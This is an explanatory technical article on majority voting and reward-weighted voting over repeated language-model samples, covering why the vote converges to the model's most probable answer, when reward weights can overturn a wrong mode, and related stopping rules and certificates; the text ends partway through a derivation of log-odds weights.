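# Majority and reward-weighted voting over sampled language-model answers, and why unlimited samples can leave the error unchanged

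## Sampling many answers and choosing one: the background

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Asked the same question twice, it will often write two different solutions, which sometimes end in different answers. Repeated sampling makes use of this variation by asking the model the same question many times, collecting the answers and applying a rule to choose one. The simplest rule is a vote. Developers use voting mostly where answers are short and either right or wrong, as in mathematics or multiple-choice science. Researchers classify the approach as test-time scaling, or inference scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers a question rather than during its training.

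Each extra sample takes more computation but may not make voting any more accurate. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that on some questions voting has a constant error however many samples it counts, even if the votes are weighted using exact knowledge of each answer's quality.

### From one prompt to many answers

At every step the model gives each possible next token a score, the logit. The sampling program divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum (the softmax function). It then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 the program always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. At any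 higher temperature, solutions to the same prompt can differ, and one different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

How often a question comes out right depends on this setting. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model was always right at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or it was always wrong at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then declined. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, describe an extreme case from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. A small Qwen3 model solved one question in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. (Two against zero is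 thin evidence by itself: a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 would still produce 1,024 straight failures about 14% of the time.)

The model that produces the samples is the base model. Papers often call it the reference policy and write it π_ref.

The vote counts final answers. Voting on whole solutions would be useless, because they may run to hundreds of words and two rarely match word for word. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted their models with worked examples ending in "The answer is", and for arithmetic a parser took the first number after that phrase. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this step as a function, Extract, that maps a full solution to its answer.

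A second step groups answers that mean the same thing, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Di and colleagues cluster answers by mathematical equivalence. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses numerical normalisation for grade-school problems and the checking tool Math-Verify for harder ones. It treats an output with no readable answer as an abstention.

How answers are extracted and counted can change the results substantially. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, replaced a mathematical parser with one that reads only the last boxed expression. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 36.5% of a small model's outputs then had no usable answer, and voting accuracy fell from 54.92% to 37.36%. In an older collection of outputs, 22.64% were unreadable, and accuracy differed by up to 49 points depending on whether these were counted as abstentions or grouped as one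 shared wrong answer.

After extraction and grouping, each possible answer has a probability: the chance that one fresh sample ends in it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, write this as a sum over every reasoning path that leads to the answer,

P(a) = Σ_r π_ref(r, a | question),

where r runs over all the reasoning the model could write before giving answer a. These probabilities together make up the answer distribution, and the most probable answer, right or wrong, is its mode.

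Suppose the right answer to a question is 18. The base model answers 18 with probability 0.1, 20 with probability 0.3, and each of twelve other wrong numbers with probability 0.05, so the mode is 20.

Real distributions can be similarly lumpy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 samples per MATH-500 problem from a Llama model with one billion parameters. They computed an effective number of answers, one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, and got a median of about thirteen. (For the invented question it is 7.7.)

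The outcome of a vote depends on both the success rate and whether the wrong answers agree with each other. Gui and colleagues give an example with 20 stored answers, eight of them correct, where the vote is taken over nine answers drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if all twelve differ.

### Frequency and reward scores

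A selection rule can use two sources of information, answer frequency and reward scores. An answer's frequency is the number of samples that gave it. Frequencies can be counted directly from the samples, and they approximate the model's distribution over answers. Reward scores usually come from a separate reward model, which takes the question and a solution as input and estimates how good the solution is.

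Majority voting returns the most common answer, even if it makes up less than half of the samples. Reward-weighted voting turns reward scores into voting weights and returns the answer with the largest total weight. Best-of-N returns the sampled answer with the highest reward score, regardless of how often it occurs. On the invented question, majority voting over many samples returns 20, while Best-of-N returns 18 if the reward model scores it above every wrong answer in the sample.

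Wang and colleagues gave majority voting its other common name, self-consistency. They drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single answer at temperature zero. For PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, voting raised accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They reasoned that correct solutions, however varied, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. This hypothesis about the answer distribution is false for the invented question.

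They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to good and bad solutions. This is one reason to use a reward model.

### Reward, regret and coverage

Most of the formal vocabulary comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). The true reward r* is an answer's actual quality, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For an arithmetic question, r* is 1 if the number is right and 0 otherwise. For a program, it might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The selection rule has no access to r*, so it uses the reward model's estimate, r̂.

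The usual measure of the reward model's accuracy is its mean squared error,

ε_RM² = average of (r̂ − r*)²,

where the average runs over answers in the proportions in which the base model produces them. Say the reward model gives the wrong answer 20 a score of 0.5 and scores everything else exactly. The error is then 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075, and ε_RM is about 0.27. Rare answers hardly count in this average. If the reward model gives full marks to a wrong answer that has probability 0.0001, the mean squared error grows by only 0.0001, though Best-of-N will return that answer, or one tied with it, whenever it turns up.

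The sampling budget N is the number of answers sampled for one question. The submission count k is the number of distinct answers the rule may submit, and only the best of them counts. A system that samples 100 solutions and offers its user three different answers has N = 100 and k = 3.

The related term pass@k can be confusing because it is used in two ways. In benchmark papers it usually means the probability that at least one of k samples is right, without any selection. If each sample is right with probability 0.1, pass@5 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that replacing the true probability in that formula with an observed success rate gives estimates that are too low on average. The standard estimator instead takes n stored samples, c of them correct, and computes the chance that a random subset of k contains a correct one: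 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Di and colleagues apply pass@k to k answers that a rule has picked from N samples, so their measure also depends on how well the rule picks.

Regret is the true reward of the best answer minus the expected true reward of the best submitted answer. When the one right answer has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, regret is the probability that no submitted answer is right, so a rule that succeeds 70% of the time has a regret of 0.3.

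The coverage coefficient C* measures how hard it is to sample the right answer. In general, it is an average ratio of an ideal policy's probabilities to the base model's. When only one answer is correct, it equals one divided by the base model's probability of that answer. In the invented question, that probability is 0.1, so C* = 10, and it takes ten samples on average to get a correct answer. The probability that every sample is wrong is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, with twenty samples, and less than 3 in 100,000 with a hundred.

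### Absent answers and unchosen answers

A final answer can be wrong for two reasons. The correct answer may be absent, meaning that no sample reached it, or unchosen, meaning that at least one sample reached it but the rule returned a different answer. With 20 samples on the invented question, the correct answer, 18, is absent in 12% of runs. In most of the other runs, at least one sample reaches 18, but the wrong answer, 20, wins the vote.

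Sampling many answers and choosing one can fail because the correct answer is never sampled, or because it is sampled but not chosen. If the model gives the correct answer any non-zero probability, drawing enough samples will almost surely fix the first problem. It may not fix the second, because as the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. The voting theorem of Di and colleagues concerns this second problem.

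Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Large Language Monkeys*, between coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, and precision, the ability to identify the correct samples. (Their coverage describes a whole benchmark, whereas C* describes one question.) They sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 times per problem on 128 problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Accuracy under the most improved of the voting and reward-model rules they tried rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so nearly all the newly found correct answers went unchosen.

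Such figures somewhat overstate the quality of the samples, because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. When Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe increased the samples per problem from 1,024 to 13,312, the model reached new correct final answers, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning behind them and rejected it in every case.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent split in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, for open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and only four samples per problem. Their test sets mix original problems with altered versions. JEEBench consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

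| Benchmark | Vote correct | Correct answer unchosen | Correct answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| JEEBench | 24.0% | 17.9% | 58.2% |

Both failures become more common as problems get harder, but the correct answer being absent from the samples increases faster than the vote missing it when it is present, as expected with only four samples. With larger budgets, missed votes account for more of the errors. In Bay and Yearick's 256-sample data, the correct answer is absent for 12% of the problems and the vote gets 45% right, so for the other 43% the correct answer was sampled but not chosen.

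Better selection cannot always improve accuracy much, though. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with five samples per question. In 87.54% of cases, all five samples gave the same letter. A perfect selector would have scored about three points higher than taking the first sample. In roughly half the cases no sample was right, so no selection rule could have helped. Agrawal and colleagues likewise found that, for larger models, better selection could add only 2.1 points on GSM8K.

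### What a worst-case claim says

The theorem about voting has the form "there exists an instance". An instance fully specifies one question: the possible answers and, for each one, the base model's probability, the true reward and the reward model's score. A hard instance is one on which a given rule does badly. A mathematician can prove this kind of theorem by writing down an instance and calculating how the rule performs on it, even if no actual language model behaves as the instance specifies.

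Di and colleagues call a rule scaling-monotonic if a large enough N and an accurate enough reward model can make its regret as small as desired. For a given k and C*, this must hold on every instance, so a single instance with constant regret shows that a rule is not scaling-monotonic. If voting has constant regret on even one instance, a large budget and a good reward model alone cannot guarantee that it will work.

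We can't tell from the exception how many real questions resemble it. A rule with a terrible worst case may do well on 99 questions out of 100, and slightly better on them than a rule with a better guarantee. Di and colleagues observe that majority voting performs well when the base model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect ones, and they leave bounds that adapt to the particular instance for future work.

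## How majority voting works and what it converges to

The formula for majority voting over N samples with extracted answers a₁, …, a_N is:

vote(a₁, …, a_N) = the answer a that maximises the number of i with aᵢ = a.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) define the rule this way in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*. They don't use it for programming tasks, where it is hard to check efficiently whether two programs are equivalent.

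A voting program also needs a way to break ties and a policy for unreadable outputs. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, break ties arbitrarily. If the program picks at random among the leaders, voting over two samples is exactly as accurate as using one. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the other. Both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the program picks the correct one half the time. The total probability of a correct answer is p² + p(1 − p) = p, so voting needs at least three samples to improve accuracy.

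*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) puts outputs without a valid answer in a separate category, U, which always counts as wrong. Suppose that U has probability 0.35, the correct answer 0.30, and no other answer more than 0.20. If U is allowed to win the vote, it will win with enough samples. If the program discards U outputs before counting, the correct answer will win with enough samples, because discarding them divides every other probability by 0.65 and leaves their order unchanged. The rest of this section assumes that every output has a valid answer.

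### Convergence to the mode

To prove that the vote settles on the mode as N grows, let the mode have probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, and assume the gap δ = p₁ − p₂ is positive. Assume also that the model has finitely many possible answers, which holds if answers have a maximum length.

By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability, so from some N onwards every share is within δ/2 of its probability. The mode's share is then above p₁ − δ/2, and every other share is below p₂ + δ/2. These bounds are equal because δ = p₁ − p₂, so the mode has the most votes for every N from that point on.

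The proof does not depend on which answer is correct. As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a single question therefore tends to 1 if the most probable answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. The exception is when the top two answers are exactly equally probable. The lead then keeps switching between them, and each wins the vote about half the time.

Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues extends this to a whole benchmark. If every question has a unique mode, then as N grows

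accuracy with N samples → the share of questions whose mode is correct.

They also prove that expected accuracy gets there exponentially fast: its distance from the limit is at most a constant times c^(−N), for some c greater than 1. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sum of independent, bounded terms can stray from its mean. For one question, it bounds the probability that the vote misses the mode by

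(number of possible answers) × e^(−Nδ²/2).

Exponential convergence can still be slow because the question with the smallest gap determines c. If a question's top two answers are 0.01 apart, its bound takes 20,000 samples to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7).

### How fast the vote settles

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives a sharper bound by comparing two answers directly. Let one answer have probability p and the other a smaller probability q. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the more probable answer, −1 if it gives the less probable one, and 0 otherwise, and D is the sum of the scores. The less probable answer gets at least as many votes as the more probable one exactly when D ≤ 0.

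For any t > 0, D ≤ 0 is the same event as e^(−tD) ≥ 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is at most its mean. Since the samples are independent, the mean of e^(−tD) is a product of N equal factors, which gives

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ (p·e^(−t) + q·e^t + 1 − p − q)^N.

The expression in brackets is smallest when e^t = √(p/q). The first two terms are then both √(pq), and the bracket becomes 1 − p − q + 2√(pq). Hence

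P(the less probable answer ties or wins) ≤ (1 − (√p − √q)²)^N.

If the correct answer is the mode, summing this bound over the wrong answers limits the chance that the vote is wrong. The same bound limits the chance that the vote is right if a wrong answer is the mode. For this reason, Li and Long (2026) call voting a "mode amplifier" in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*.

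Suppose a question's correct answer has probability 0.30 and its wrong answers have 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. For each rival at 0.20, the bound on the chance of a tie or a loss is 0.9899^N, which is too loose to be useful for small N. At 100 samples the bound is 36%, while the true chance is about 9%. With 100 samples, the vote is right about 84% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. At 500 samples the bounds for all four rivals add up to less than 2%, and at 1,000 to about 1 in 8,500.

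Now keep the correct answer at 0.30 but give one wrong answer 0.35, and spread the remaining 0.35 so thinly that no two samples ever share one of the other wrong answers. The bound on the correct answer's chances is 0.9981^N, so accuracy must go to zero, but it doesn't go there directly:

| Samples | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote accuracy | 30% | 33% | 42% | 27% | 2.5% |

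Accuracy rises at first because the thinly spread answers get one vote each and soon fall behind. That leaves a nearly even contest between the correct answer, at 0.30, and its rival, at 0.35, which the correct answer wins a little under half the time. The rival's small advantage becomes decisive only after hundreds of samples. Someone who tested voting on this question with ten samples would conclude that it works and that taking more samples would improve accuracy further.

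### Why scattered errors help

In both cases the correct answer had the same probability, well below one half. To win the vote in the long run, it only has to be more probable than any single wrong answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so if the errors were spread evenly, a correct answer with a probability barely above 0.1% would eventually win.

The opposite extreme is a question with only two possible answers. All errors then fall on the same wrong answer, so the correct answer needs more than half of the probability to win the vote. For a given success rate, this is the worst case, because spreading the errors over several wrong answers would lower the probability of the most likely wrong answer.

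Two-answer questions are also the slowest to settle for a given gap between the top two. The quantity in the bound can be rewritten as

(√p − √q)² = (p − q)² / (√p + √q)²,

and for a fixed p − q this is smallest when p + q = 1. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) uses such a question, with probabilities (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, to prove that voting can need on the order of 1/Δ² samples. With a gap of 0.05, 1/Δ² is 400, and after 400 samples the less probable answer still leads about 16% of the time.

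Majority voting typically uses too few samples to separate answers with similar probabilities. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated, very roughly, that 64 samples are enough to reliably distinguish the top two answers only if their probabilities differ by 0.25.

### From single questions to benchmark curves

A benchmark's majority-vote accuracy is the average of the accuracies on its questions. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches 1 on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct and 0 on the others, so the average levels off at the share of questions in the first group. Pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples, keeps rising after that.

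Average accuracy can fall toward its limit as the number of samples grows. Wu and colleagues write expected accuracy as the limit minus a shrinking term, but their proof bounds the distance in both directions, so accuracy can also approach the limit from above. In 2024, Chen and colleagues observed a fall with GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions from the AVeriTeC dataset. Accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the samples per question from 2 to 1,000. On one of the hard questions, the model gave the correct verdict with probability 34% and a particular wrong one with probability 56%.

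They explained the shape with a simple model in which every question has two possible answers. A fraction α of the questions are easy, with a success rate p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with a success rate p₂ below one half. For α = 0.6, p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4, accuracy is 67.0% with one sample, 70.4% with three, 71.1% with five and 70.9% with seven, and from there it declines to 60%. The easy questions make nearly all their gains in the first few samples. The hard ones are closer to a coin toss, so they lose ground more slowly and go on losing it after the gains have run out. If the hard questions are the lopsided ones, as with p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.1, the curve can fall first and rise later. (In the paper's Theorem 2, the printed condition on α for these two shapes has its inequality reversed.)

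Such declines seem to be exceptions. Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 more recent open models on mathematics and science questions and reported that accuracy generally increases with N.

The success rate of a single sample doesn't determine where the curve ends. Chen and colleagues' mixture starts at 67% and ends at 60%, but if every question had a success rate of 67%, the curve would start at the same point and end at 100%. For yes-or-no decisions, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the tightest possible upper and lower bounds on vote accuracy for any number of samples, given the average success rate and how much it varies between questions. Asking each question twice is enough to estimate both.

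The plateau also depends on the sampling settings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, found that raising the temperature lowered the accuracy of single samples but raised the accuracy at which the vote converged, often up to a temperature of about 1.0. With few samples, lower temperatures did better because the vote settled sooner. But *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that, as the number of samples grows without limit, extra variety helps voting only where it makes the correct answer the most common one, and that it can also lower the correct answer's rank.

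### What stopping rules and certificates guarantee

Some votes are settled after three samples while others are still undecided after three hundred, so drawing the same number for every question is wasteful. Several methods therefore keep sampling until the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. After each sample, Komiyama and colleagues recompute a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the counts fit the hypothesis that the current leader is the "true majority" than the hypothesis that it is not. They stop sampling when the factor passes a threshold or the budget runs out. Their calculation reserves some probability for answers that have not yet appeared.

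They use "true majority" to mean the most probable answer. They prove that the method returns this answer with probability 1 as the threshold and the maximum budget grow. They call the accuracy of an infinitely large vote best-of-∞, which is the same plateau as in Wu and colleagues' theorem. They put it at 90.0% on AIME 2025 for the open model GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for the smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2.

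A vote over samples from both models reached 93.3%. Pooling can help because it changes the answer distribution. Suppose two models each give the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, but the wrong answer is different for each model. A vote over either model's samples alone fails. If half the samples come from each model, the correct answer stays at 0.4 while each wrong answer drops to about 0.25. Pooling doesn't help if both models have the same most common wrong answer.

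Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) offer a formal certificate in *Certified Self-Consistency*. Their procedure tests whether the leader is significantly ahead of the runner-up, and also of all the other answers combined. The guarantee holds even though the data decide when sampling stops: the probability of certifying an answer other than the mode is at most a chosen ε. The expected number of samples is roughly

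2(p + q)/(p − q)² × ln(1/ε),

where p and q are the probabilities of the top two answers. At ε = 5%, this comes to about 1,560 samples for the question with a wrong answer at 0.35 and the correct one at 0.30. What those samples would help to certify is the wrong answer.

Other certificates establish different properties of the answer distribution. With *CITE* (2026), the user names an answer in advance and tests whether it is the unique mode. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) certifies that an answer has more than half of the probability, which is a stronger claim than being the mode but still doesn't establish correctness. The wrong verdict in Chen and colleagues' example would qualify because it has 56% of the probability. A correct answer that leads with only 30% would fall short of the threshold, however many samples are drawn.

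All these guarantees assume independent samples. If every sample continues the same partial solution to save computation, the vote shares converge to the distribution of answers given that partial solution, which may have a different mode. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) examines what the certificates still control when samples are correlated.

Certifying accuracy requires questions with known answers. Li and Long used 659 labelled GSM8K problems to certify, with 95% confidence, that a voting system built on gpt-4.1-mini has an error rate of at most 10.9%. On problems held back for checking, the error rate was 3.9%. This kind of certificate applies to the average over similar questions, so a user can't use it to determine which individual votes to trust.

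Stopping rules still save computation. In Li and Long's tests of a Qwen model on GSM8K, sampling until one answer led by three votes, up to a maximum of nine samples, matched the accuracy of 17 samples per question and used 21% as many tokens.

### Why no rule based on counts alone can avoid the error

No rule that uses only the answer counts can work on every question, even one that picks the runner-up when the leading answer looks suspicious. Suppose that on each of two questions the model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, but A is correct on the first question and B is correct on the second. The counts follow the same distribution on both questions, so the rule returns A with the same probability s on both. It is therefore correct with probability s on the first question and at most 1 − s on the second.

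A rule that picks A with probability s has an error rate of 1 − s on the question where A is correct and at least s on the question where B is correct. These rates add up to at least 1, so the rule fails at least half the time on one of the questions. This holds for any number of samples, even if the rule uses randomness or chooses when to stop. Knowing the exact answer distribution wouldn't help, because it is the same for both questions.

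Voting can still be the best rule that uses only answer counts, provided that questions where A is correct are more common than questions where B is. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe the mode as the optimal "model-relative" prediction, meaning that it would be the answer most likely to be right if the model's probabilities accurately reflected each answer's chance of being right. The theorems above don't establish how often real models' modes are wrong, which has to be measured empirically.

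Improving on the mode for both questions requires information beyond the vote counts. A majority vote among people also fails on whether Los Angeles is west of Reno, because most wrongly believe it is. The "surprisingly popular" method, which *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* applies to football games and elections, also asks people how many others will agree with them. Those who know the right answer often know that most others don't, so the extra question sometimes lets a correct minority win. For language models, the extra information usually comes from a reward model.

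## How reward-weighted voting works

Reward-weighted voting gives each sample a weight that depends on its reward score, so an answer with few samples can win if those samples score high enough.

### Two forms of the rule

Wu and colleagues add up the scores of individual solutions. If sample i ends in answer aᵢ and the reward model gives its solution the score ρᵢ, then

total(a) = the sum of ρᵢ over all samples i with aᵢ = a.

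Di and colleagues multiply an answer's frequency by a single weight for that answer:

total(a) = (a's share of the samples) × w(r̂(a)),

where r̂(a) is the answer's reward score and the weight function w is increasing.

The two forms are equivalent if the first uses w(score) as its weights and all solutions that reach the same answer have the same score. Their totals then differ only by the factor N. In practice, scores vary among solutions that reach the same answer, so the second form needs a way to combine them. Di and colleagues average them in their experiments. With w(r) = r, the forms still agree, because the number of solutions multiplied by their average score is the sum of their scores.

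With other weight functions, the two methods can return different answers. Suppose two solutions give answer A and score 0.2 and 0.8, two solutions give answer B and both score 0.55, and w squares the score. Summing the squared scores gives a total of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 for A and 0.605 for B, so A wins. Averaging each answer's scores first, then squaring the average and multiplying by the number of solutions, gives 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 for A and still 0.605 for B, so B wins.

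### The limit and the ratio test

Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues gives the limit of the weighted vote. As N grows, the vote settles on the answer that maximises

Σ_r π_ref(r, a | question) × ρ(r, a),

where r again runs over all the reasoning that could lead to a. This sum equals P(a) × m(a), where P(a) is the answer's probability and m(a) is the average weight of the solutions that reach it.

The proof is the same as for the plain vote, except that it uses P(a) × m(a), the average amount each sample adds to a's total, instead of P(a). If the weights lie between 0 and 1, the vote again converges exponentially fast, at a rate set by the gap between the two largest values of P(a) × m(a).

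With positive weights, the correct answer c beats a rival b in the limit exactly when

m(c) / m(b) > P(b) / P(c).

To win the vote, the correct answer must have a larger total weight than every wrong answer. If a wrong answer is sampled three times as often as the correct one, the correct answer's average weight must be more than three times the wrong answer's.

In the invented question from earlier, the correct answer, 18, has probability 0.1, and the most common answer, 20, has probability 0.3. Suppose that solutions ending in 18 score 0.8 and all others score 0.2. Weighting then reverses the vote, because 18 is a third as likely as 20 but scores four times as high. The product of probability and score is 0.08 for 18 and 0.06 for 20. The reversal is reliable only with many samples, since the correct answer wins about 75% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 1,000.

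Now suppose the solutions ending in 20 are more persuasive and score 0.4. The score ratio falls to 2, and the products are 0.08 for 18 and 0.12 for 20, so adding samples makes weighted voting more certain to return 20, the wrong answer. Best-of-N would return 18 whenever it appeared in the samples, because 18 still has the higher score.

Only the ratios between weights affect the result, so doubling every weight changes nothing. Adding a constant to every weight changes those ratios and can change the result. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the program adds 10 to each, the weights are nearly equal and the outcome is close to a plain vote.

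### Is "better than random" enough?

Wu and colleagues conclude informally from their theorems that weighted voting has a higher accuracy limit than plain voting if the reward model is "better than random", meaning that it gives correct solutions higher rewards on average. Whether this conclusion holds depends on what the average covers.

Suppose that on every question the correct answer has a higher average score than each wrong answer. In the limit, the weighted vote then still gets right every question that the plain vote gets right, because the frequency ratio is below 1 and the score ratio is above 1. It also corrects the questions where a wrong answer is the mode but the score ratio exceeds the frequency ratio. Accuracy in the limit therefore can't fall, but it stays the same if every wrong mode is like the 20 that scored 0.4, which weighting doesn't correct.

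Weighted voting can choose a wrong answer even when correct solutions score higher on average than wrong solutions to the same question. For example, the correct answer might have probability 0.4 and an average score of 0.6. One wrong answer has probability 0.3 and a score of 0.9, and the remaining 0.3 is spread thinly over wrong answers that score 0.1. Wrong solutions then score 0.5 on average, so the reward model is better than random. But weighted voting favors the answer with the highest product of probability and average score, which is 0.24 for the correct answer and 0.27 for the high-scoring wrong one. On a benchmark made up of such questions, accuracy would approach 100% under plain voting and zero under weighted voting as the number of samples grows.

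Averages over many questions are even less informative. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A scorer gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. If the two kinds of question are equally common, correct answers score 0.905 on average and wrong ones 0.095. The scorer is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time. Yet weighting by these scores never changes a vote, because all answers to the same question get the same weight.

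In Wu and colleagues' experiments, weighting helped with ordinary sampling. With 32 samples per question on MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 36.1% to 39.7% for Mistral-7B and from 35.4% to 39.5% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Weighting helped less consistently with REBASE, their tree search, which uses the reward model to decide which partial solutions to extend. It lowered Llama3's accuracy from 45.2% to 43.7%, and with eight samples it lowered Llemma-34B's from 43.9% to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the search has already favoured high-scoring solutions, so the remaining scores vary too little to be of much use.

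### Sources of weights

An outcome reward model scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) built one by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,701 solutions labelled right or wrong. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes". They adjusted this probability on separate calibration problems, raised it to a tuned power of 1 or 2, and used the result as the voting weight.

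With 16 samples per problem, weighting raised accuracy from 42.9% to 53.4% on an older set of hard geometry problems. On a newer set, consisting mostly of problems that a reference solver had failed to solve, it rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%, although 68.9% of the problems had a correct answer among the samples. The results on the newer set depended heavily on how often the correct answer occurred:

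| Correct samples out of 16 | Weighted vote | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 26.6% |
| 3 or more | 75.6% | 67.7% |

The ratio test explains much of this pattern. In reward-weighted voting, a lone correct solution must score higher than all the solutions for the leading wrong answer combined, whereas in Best-of-N it only has to score higher than each of them. But Best-of-N also does poorly on rare answers, so the verifier's scores are part of the cause. If the verifier had ranked the solutions at random, Best-of-N would have picked a lone correct one 6.25% of the time.

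A process reward model scores the steps of a solution as well as its end. Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llemma-34B on the Math-Shepherd dataset to output a score after each step. Training on steps gives the model more detailed feedback, but a voting program still has to reduce the step scores to one weight per solution.

The base model can also supply the weights itself. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this confidence-informed self-consistency, or CISC. After each solution, they add a prompt of about 20 tokens asking the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1. The confidence c is the probability that it assigns to the token 1, a measure known as P(True). They then apply a softmax across the samples. Its denominator is the same for every sample, so each vote in effect has the weight

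e^(c/T),

where T is a temperature, separate from the one used for sampling. As T grows, the weights become equal and the rule turns into a plain vote. As T approaches zero, the single most confident solution decides the outcome. Two solutions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 have a weight ratio of 1.1 at T = 1 and 2.7 at T = 0.1. Taubenfeld and colleagues tune T for each model on held-out questions, because P(True) values tend to lie close together.

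They tested nine open models on four datasets. On average, a plain vote needed 18.6 samples to match CISC with ten, so CISC used 46% fewer samples. They also compared P(True) with other measures of confidence, including ratings that the model states in words and the length-adjusted probability of the solution. The third column below shows how often a correct solution had higher confidence than an incorrect solution to the same question.

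| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Correct solution ranked higher | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the solution | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated confidence measure saved the fewest samples. The measures that saved more were exactly those that better ranked right solutions above wrong ones within the same question. Even P(True) ranked the wrong solution at least as high as the right one in more than a third of pairs. Such a weak signal can speed up a vote heading for the right answer, but it seldom produces the large weight ratios needed to overturn a frequent error.

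Weighting reduces the number of samples needed because it widens the correct answer's lead. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' example with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 samples for a plain vote to reach 90% accuracy. If correct votes count double, fewer than ten are enough.

### Log-odds weights for independent voters

Decision theory gives an exact formula for the best weights under three assumptions. First, the K possible answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Second, voter i is right with probability xᵢ and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong answers at random. Third, the voters are independent given the correct answer.

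If a is the correct answer, the probability of the observed votes is the product of

- xᵢ for every voter who chose a, and
- (1 − xᵢ)/(K − 1) for every voter who chose something else.

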